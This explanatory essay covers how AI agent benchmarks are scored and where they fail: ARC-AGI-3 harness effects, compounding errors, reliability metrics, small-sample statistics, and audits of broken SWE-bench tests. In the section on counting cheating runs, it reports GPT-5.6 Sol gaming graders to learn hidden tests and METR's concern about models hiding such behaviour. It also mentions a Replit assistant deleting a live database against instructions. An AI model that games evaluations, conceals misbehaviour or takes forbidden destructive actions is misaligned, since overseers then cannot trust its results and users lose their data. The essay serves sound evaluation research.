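On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. If the manuscripts needed referees at the same rate as First Proof's 39 solutions, checking them would take about 555 specialists.

The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, since specialists had had little time to read the manuscripts.

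About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean would reject a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument, so for these results a reader mainly has to confirm that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. Someone still has to check the rest line by line. Lean can't show whether any of the results are new or important.

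A verified proof is also stronger evidence about the theorem than about the model. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce successes without reporting the number of failures, the cost or the amount of human guidance. OpenAI disclosed some of this information. It said it posed about 4,000 problems and that an average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But 372 out of 4,000 isn't a success rate, because a family can contain several results and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only results it considered significant enough.

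OpenAI didn't release its prompts or say how much computing it used on each problem. The company says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. That advice seems right even for the theorems with a Lean proof, because Lean checks the proof but doesn't record who or what produced it.

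Formal proof has been too laborious to replace referees. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the paper could cite. Benchmarks that require Lean may therefore underestimate what models can do in ordinary mathematics. But the work required may be falling quickly. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify. If that becomes typical, specialists could spend most of their time checking whether the formal statements are the right ones, and much less on the proofs.

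## What changes when the test is a multi-step task

GPT-6 Astra could spend up to 72 hours on an Erdős conjecture, but each attempt was judged only on the one proof it produced. Many newer tests put an agent in an environment that changes with every action, such as a code repository, a website or a game. The result depends on a long series of decisions, and the score reflects the budget of actions or dollars as well as the model and its harness.

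### One item from start to finish

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2, is a set of small puzzle games that are new to the player. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the rules. A run of one game (ID s5i5) goes roughly like this.

The game starts with a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The harness sends it to the model as text, with a short instruction that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nothing explains the controls or what counts as winning. The model replies with one action. Depending on the game, the action may be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. For a click, ARC Prize's software requires two coordinates between 0 and 63.

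The harness passes the model's action to the game, which works out the new grid, and then sends that grid back to the model. In s5i5, the player has to discover that some cells are controls that rotate coloured parts or change their length. Astra worked this out and left itself notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for the parts in colours 8 and 10.

When the game program detects that the grid has reached a winning state, the level ends and the next one begins. The run ends when the agent finishes the last level or uses five times as many actions on a level as a human baseline. A program then calculates the score from the levels completed and the actions used, without using the model's notes or reasoning.

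A software repair task has the same parts. The agent starts with a copy of a program and a bug report, and its actions are commands and edits. A set of tests usually checks the final code, though the tests may be faulty.

### How moves become a score

*VISTA* (2026), a study of a harness for these games, gives the formula in the official scoring program:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the agent used on a level, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. Ten members of the public tried each game. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

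Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. In this invented run, the agent finishes four levels:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 44% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

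The game score is 5.33 ÷ 15, or 36%. An agent that finished all five levels with 68% more actions than the baseline would also get 36%, so you can't tell from the score alone whether an agent got stuck or just used more actions. A second rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. Here the cap is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however few actions the agent used.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent with the right tools could simulate the game a million times between two moves without lowering its score, so the score measures how much experience of the game the agent needed, not how much computation it used.

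The limit of five times the baseline saves money, but an agent that exceeds it on one level also loses the chance to score on later levels. An agent that took six times the baseline on the first of five levels and then matched it on the other four would score 94% without the limit and 0% with it. Such runs are probably rare, because the first level is meant to be easy. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the limit's effect on scores negligible because an agent that exceeds it would get less than 4% for that level anyway, but this reasoning leaves out the later levels.

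A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person gets. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same 55 games. The full results cover six settings for how much the model reasons.

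| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain (points) | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
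| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

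The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. Both are general settings and contain no advice about the games.

At every effort level, the adapter raised Astra's score by more than 35 points and was cheaper. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter.

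ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games through a minimal interface, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It also hired researchers to build elaborate harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. On one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. This is a good reason to distrust harnesses designed with some of the games in view, but a much weaker objection to the adapter, which is not specific to these games.

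OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex run that way, so a test that discards the reasoning measures a setup few customers use. With both settings on, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. The human comparison also partly favours OpenAI. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter is closer to the human tests in that respect, although the human testers had no written notes.

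Both figures are legitimate, but we should measure how far models have improved by comparing Astra's 62.7% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness, while 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison also credits the model with the effect of the harness. The 92-point rise can't be divided exactly between the model and the harness, because the same harness helps some models more than others.

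The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out that writing out reasoning step by step began as something outsiders added to a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI sold Astra only with its memory switched on, few people would call that memory part of the harness.

The reported score also depends on which settings are chosen. According to TNW, the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the run at maximum effort, but the published version gave 99.99%. The nearest result in ARC Prize's table is 99.9%, the best of the six adapter runs. The best score from several runs tends to overstate a model's performance, but here that could explain only one or two percentage points.

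The test captures little further improvement once models score near its ceiling. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The formula would give about 430% for a level completed at that rate, but level scores are capped at 115%. A later model that used half as many actions as Astra would get the same score on that level. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability but doesn't claim that it is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

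### Harnesses and budgets on other tests

According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It is hard to say how much of such a result is due to the model, because the human testers had no way to write and run code.

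Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to reduce this confusion by running nine models on nine agent benchmarks with shared software. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness, so most published comparisons between the models also reflected differences between harnesses. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

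Surprisingly, more reasoning lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Astra also did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. Instructions affected the results too. One benchmark told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes withheld answers it had found because it wasn't sure of them. The researchers also had to discard one harness's results after finding in the logs that test data had leaked into it. The model itself may change, because some providers replace it without notice and keep the same name.

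Kapoor and colleagues report cost next to accuracy for every agent. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer o4-mini.

Budgets are also a problem for testers. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, so a strict reading of the policy would rule out both headline scores.

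### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps is

chance of success = p × p × ... × p = pᵗ

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. On a test with as many questions as GPQA Diamond, the same improvement would add fewer than two correct answers on average, about 1.2 standard errors, which is too few to distinguish from luck.

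Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a success rate of 50% and a small error rate, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at that success rate. The same improvement is hard to detect on a question test when scores are near the ceiling.

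| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Average share of 100 steps done before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | 9% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 95% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can create the illusion that progress is slowing. In one experiment, models had to look up a long list of numbers in a dictionary and add them up. In a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. By the formula, that fivefold difference corresponds to per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%.

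The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that no mistake can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption fails. They gave models the dictionary and one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, much higher than the first-turn rate.

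To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. The more of those answers were wrong, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models that answer directly seem to treat their past mistakes as a pattern to continue, and making the models larger didn't help. Reasoning models from the same family kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

One possible reason is that these reasoning models didn't see their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that answer directly. OpenAI found nearly the opposite on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping the reasoning tripled the score. The tasks explain much of the difference. Keeping a running total requires only the last total and the next number, while a player who forgets the rules of a game has to discover them again.

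The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success when the agent can fix its own mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%.

The formula also fails when steps differ in difficulty. If a task has 99 trivial steps and one hard step that the agent completes 37% of the time, the overall success rate is 37%, the same as with a 1% error rate at each of the 100 steps. Adding another 100 trivial steps leaves the rate at 37%, but the formula would predict 13%. ARC-AGI-3 seems to be partly like this. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so the difficulty lies more in a few discoveries than in the number of moves.

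### Credit for unfinished work

A test can award points only for finished tasks, or it can give partial credit. The last two columns of the table above compare these approaches. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% takes an agent from 9% to 19% of the way through a 100-step task on average, but its chance of finishing stays below 1%, so only partial credit shows the improvement. The rise from 99% to 99.9% looks larger when only finished tasks count than it does with partial credit.

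In Artificial Analysis's test of simulated humanoid robots, GPT-6.2 Astra led with a score of 71.0 out of 100 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The score includes partial credit. If each completed attempt earned full marks, the 39 failures earned about a quarter of the available marks on average. The overall score also hides large differences between tasks. All nine models earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none of them put any laundry into the washing machine.

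Partial credit is most useful for tasks that hardly any model finishes, because scoring only completed tasks would leave every model near zero. But a partial score depends on how the designers divide up the points, and an agent that earns half of them has rarely delivered half the value. An agent that finds the right flight and enters the passenger's details, but never pays, has done most of the steps without booking the flight. The completion rate is therefore the safer number for deciding whether to rely on an agent.

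### One try, any try, every try

Testers often run each task several times and report one of three figures: the chance of success on one try, in at least one of k tries, or in all k tries. If each try at a task succeeds independently with probability p, these are

one try: p

at least one of k: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all k: pᵏ

Take two agents and a set of ten tasks. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Agent B always completes six of the tasks and never completes the other four. With five tries at each task, the averages are:

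| | One try | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie. Agent A is much better if a program can check the results and keep a good one, as with proofs in Lean. Agent B is better for work that nobody checks, such as issuing refunds, because the company can learn which tasks to give it. The figures in the table have to be calculated task by task, because using Agent B's overall average of 60% would give it only an 8% chance of succeeding in all five tries, which is too low.

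Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. For each task they take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then average over the tasks. The result is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that it completes half the time. With enough runs, Agent A gets 0.04 and Agent B gets 1. With few runs the measure is too generous. Agent A would get about 0.23 on average from five runs per task, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent.

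This is one of twelve measures. Others cover robustness, for instance the agent's accuracy when its tools fail or return data in a different order, divided by its normal accuracy. Predictability measures compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions.

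Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability had barely improved over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is ready to work alone. But part of the contrast comes from how reliability is defined. An agent that goes from completing each task 10% of the time to 50% has clearly improved, yet its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Someone deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from how often it succeeds on all k tries at a task, which is low if the agent is either weak or erratic.

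### How much ten runs can show

Long tasks are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With so few runs, chance alone could explain a doubling from 3 complete attacks in 10 runs to 6 in 10.

Fisher's exact test shows how weak this evidence is. One system succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. If the systems were equally capable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Against a system that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the other would need to succeed in 9 of 10 to meet that threshold.

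The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the lower result and 31% to 83% for the higher one, so they overlap widely. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, about 39 runs of each system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting the steps completed in each run would give more information per run, but it wouldn't measure how often a system completes the attack and takes over the network.

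Ten runs can be enough to detect a large effect. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With tools that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10. By Fisher's test, a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average model cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13, so the same model probably did perform better with the new tools.

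ARC Prize bases each published ARC-AGI-3 score on a single run, so small differences between scores are hard to interpret. For example, Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort aren't evidence that more reasoning hurts. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which compares harnesses on the 25 public games, repeats its runs but still warns that a higher average doesn't establish a significant difference. The gap between Astra's two harnesses is much more reliable, because the adapter scored more than 35 points higher at all six levels of effort.

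## Automatic graders that are wrong or gamed

Repeating a run reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a grader that gives the wrong mark every time. In ARC-AGI-3, the game detects a win, but most agent tasks end in something harder to check, such as an edited program or a changed database.

### How a program marks a task

For code, the grader usually runs unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. For a task such as booking a flight, it compares the final state of a database with the state a correct run would leave. For a short written answer, it uses string matching, checking whether the reply equals or contains the answer key.

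All three methods can reject good work or accept bad work. A state check may reject a booking because the agent chose a different flight that suits the customer equally well. A string match for "refundable" will accept "not refundable".

Let s be the share of attempts that truly succeed, r the share of good work that the grader rejects, and b the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

measured score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)b

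| True success rate | Score if 10% of good work fails | Score if 10% of bad work passes | Score with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% | 82% |

A grader that rejects good work lowers strong models' scores the most, as a wrong answer key does. One that accepts bad work raises weak models' scores the most. If a grader misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the errors cancel for a model that gets half the answers right, so its score is still 50%. But a 70-point gap between the weakest and strongest models shrinks to 56 points.

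### How SWE-bench builds an item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug in a post called an issue. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that contains the fix (the patch) and usually new tests. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the main code.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but it never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already passed and should still pass. The agent's code has to pass all of them.

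This design is weak because the developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items to remove the worst cases. The 500 items they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked by hand 40 of the 85 items that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved. They found 14 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

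The tests also accept some wrong patches. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite earlier research in which this happened on 5.2% of the Verified tasks. They say that insufficient tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places in the wrong order.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tests were holding scores back. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 items that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the items.

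In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the issue, so a working fix with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematics function, but the item described only one and the tests checked all three. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

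The 59.4% applies only to items that were difficult for o3. That is 82 items, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those and every other item were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score achieved.

Scores can exceed that ceiling, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

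OpenAI's 16% is well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%. The two reviews chose their items differently and used different criteria, so the true figure remains uncertain. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives the lower estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's set of longer tasks, 731 of which are public. The next day, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random items, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was lenient tests. One item required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another item, the developers' original test expected a wrong result, so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable.

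OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious items. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 items to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers separately reviewed the same 286 items, with five engineers reviewing each item, and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it.

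Models still passed many of the broken items. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken item had been impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been 73% by the agents' count of broken items, or 66% by the engineers'. The best model must therefore have passed broken items that made up at least 8% of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14% by the engineers'. Some of these passes were due to lenient tests. In other cases, models may have guessed the hidden requirement or known it from training.

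OpenAI probably undercounted lenient tests, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more useful for finding tests that reject good work. The engineers identified low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents identified it as the main fault in 4.1%. The LessWrong audit, which picked its items at random, found low coverage more often than any other fault.

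Everyone who checked the benchmark had a conflict of interest or a limited method. The LessWrong audit relied heavily on one AI model. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found in May that some models had passed SWE-bench Pro items without solving them, but Datacurve makes a competing test, DeepSWE. OpenAI also had an interest, since its GPT-5.5 had done badly on SWE-bench Pro in one prominent index. These checkers had different interests and all found serious faults, which is good evidence that the faults are real but weaker evidence for the exact share of items affected.

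Reproducing a score does not replace this kind of check. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes reproducing the results OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, but running the same tests again repeats their mistakes.

Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because models could pass without doing the work. It switched to DeepSWE, which *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes as 113 expert-vetted problems in five programming languages. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the switch changed the ranking. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73.

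Artificial Analysis soon dropped DeepSWE from the index too. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA as the three tests. OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks instead of adapting old pull requests.

### The agent that did nothing

Other benchmarks have these faults too. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and used their findings to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has two main requirements. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part covers honest reporting, including statistical significance and known weaknesses.

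The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

A well-known example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. In 38% of the airline tasks, the request is impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that only returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, at 35%.

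The do-nothing score is a floor, like the 25% that guessing earns on MMLU, but nobody would expect it from the test's description. On the retail tasks, the floor is only 6%. Running an empty agent takes almost no resources, so every benchmark of this kind should include the result.

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
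| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (computer use) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
| WebArena (web browsing) | The grader ignored irrelevant text and accepted some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

Some of these estimates are less firm than others. Changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld (28%), so an underestimate of 28 points assumes that the agent would have passed all 13.

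### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Even a sound set of unit tests checks only whether the code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life.

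The AI patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches must come from differences in taste or changing standards.

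METR adjusts for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. If a model passes the tests on 70% of issues and maintainers would accept its patch on 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50% (34 ÷ 68), and the gap between the two rates shrinks from 36 points to 20. Across the five models, the adjusted gap averaged 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

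The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on 47 patches. The Wilson interval for that figure runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 15 and 30 points, still large even at the low end.

Some rejected patches passed the tests even though they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, which is a grader error. Others worked but were badly written. Passing those is a grader error only if the score is meant to measure how much useful work the agent can do, rather than whether it can fix a bug.

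The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the agents had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions or feedback could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models lack the ability. It also found that maintainer acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and mostly disappeared when the researchers kept only models that had been the best at their release.

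The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which counted tests that could reject a correct fix, on items chosen because a strong model struggled with them. METR counted only correct fixes that the tests had actually rejected. When a weaker model's patch fails a bad test, the patch is often wrong anyway, so it doesn't add to METR's count.

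### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

So far, the agents have mostly been trying to do the task. A capable agent may also game the grader, which means looking for a way to satisfy it without doing the task.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In the cases METR describes, Sol exploited weaknesses in the test environment to learn about hidden tests or answers.

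| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of both.

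To see why the results differ so much, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Counting the six as failures gives a success rate of 20%, discarding them gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. We want to know the agent's success rate if it had followed the rules every time, which could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, but it may have cheated because that was easier. This rule also makes trends harder to interpret. If the next version of a model had the same ability but cheated less, its time horizon would rise. It would also rise if the model cheated just as much but hid it better, because undetected cheating counts as success.

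Counting cheating as success gives credit for an ability the test wasn't designed to measure. Finding a flaw in the grader may take skill, but it doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of software work.

Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. For Sol, discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

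METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was reasonable, but relying on the trend makes it easy to miss a real departure from it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

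How much a model cheats depends partly on the test. METR thinks the instructions in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. So two testers using the same model and tasks could get different time horizons because one stated the rules more clearly.

### What better grading costs

People can read transcripts to spot passes that the agent didn't earn, which is the most flexible remedy but also the most labor-intensive. OpenAI's two audits took at least 828 individual reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro, and those reviews checked only the benchmark items, not transcripts. Transcripts have to be reviewed again for each new model. If a tester runs 100 tasks six times each and a reviewer spends half an hour on each transcript, reviewing one model takes 300 hours.

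Reviewers also disagree with each other. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that had already been merged. Reviewers can also catch only what appears in a transcript. METR found Sol's bad behaviour fairly easy to see, and says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Stricter tests are cheaper to run because developers pay for them only once. But tests that catch more bad work also tend to reject more good work. Brand and Denain warn that extra tests can make a task impossible if only the original patch passes them.

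Stricter tests can make scores more accurate for weak models but less accurate for strong ones. Suppose new tests cut the share of bad work that passes from 10% to 2%, but raise the share of good work that fails from 2% to 10%. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, the measured score falls from 27.6% to 19.6%, much closer to the true rate. For a model with a true rate of 90%, it falls from 89.2% to 81.2%, much further from the true rate. Benchmark developers should therefore worry more about rejecting good work as models improve.

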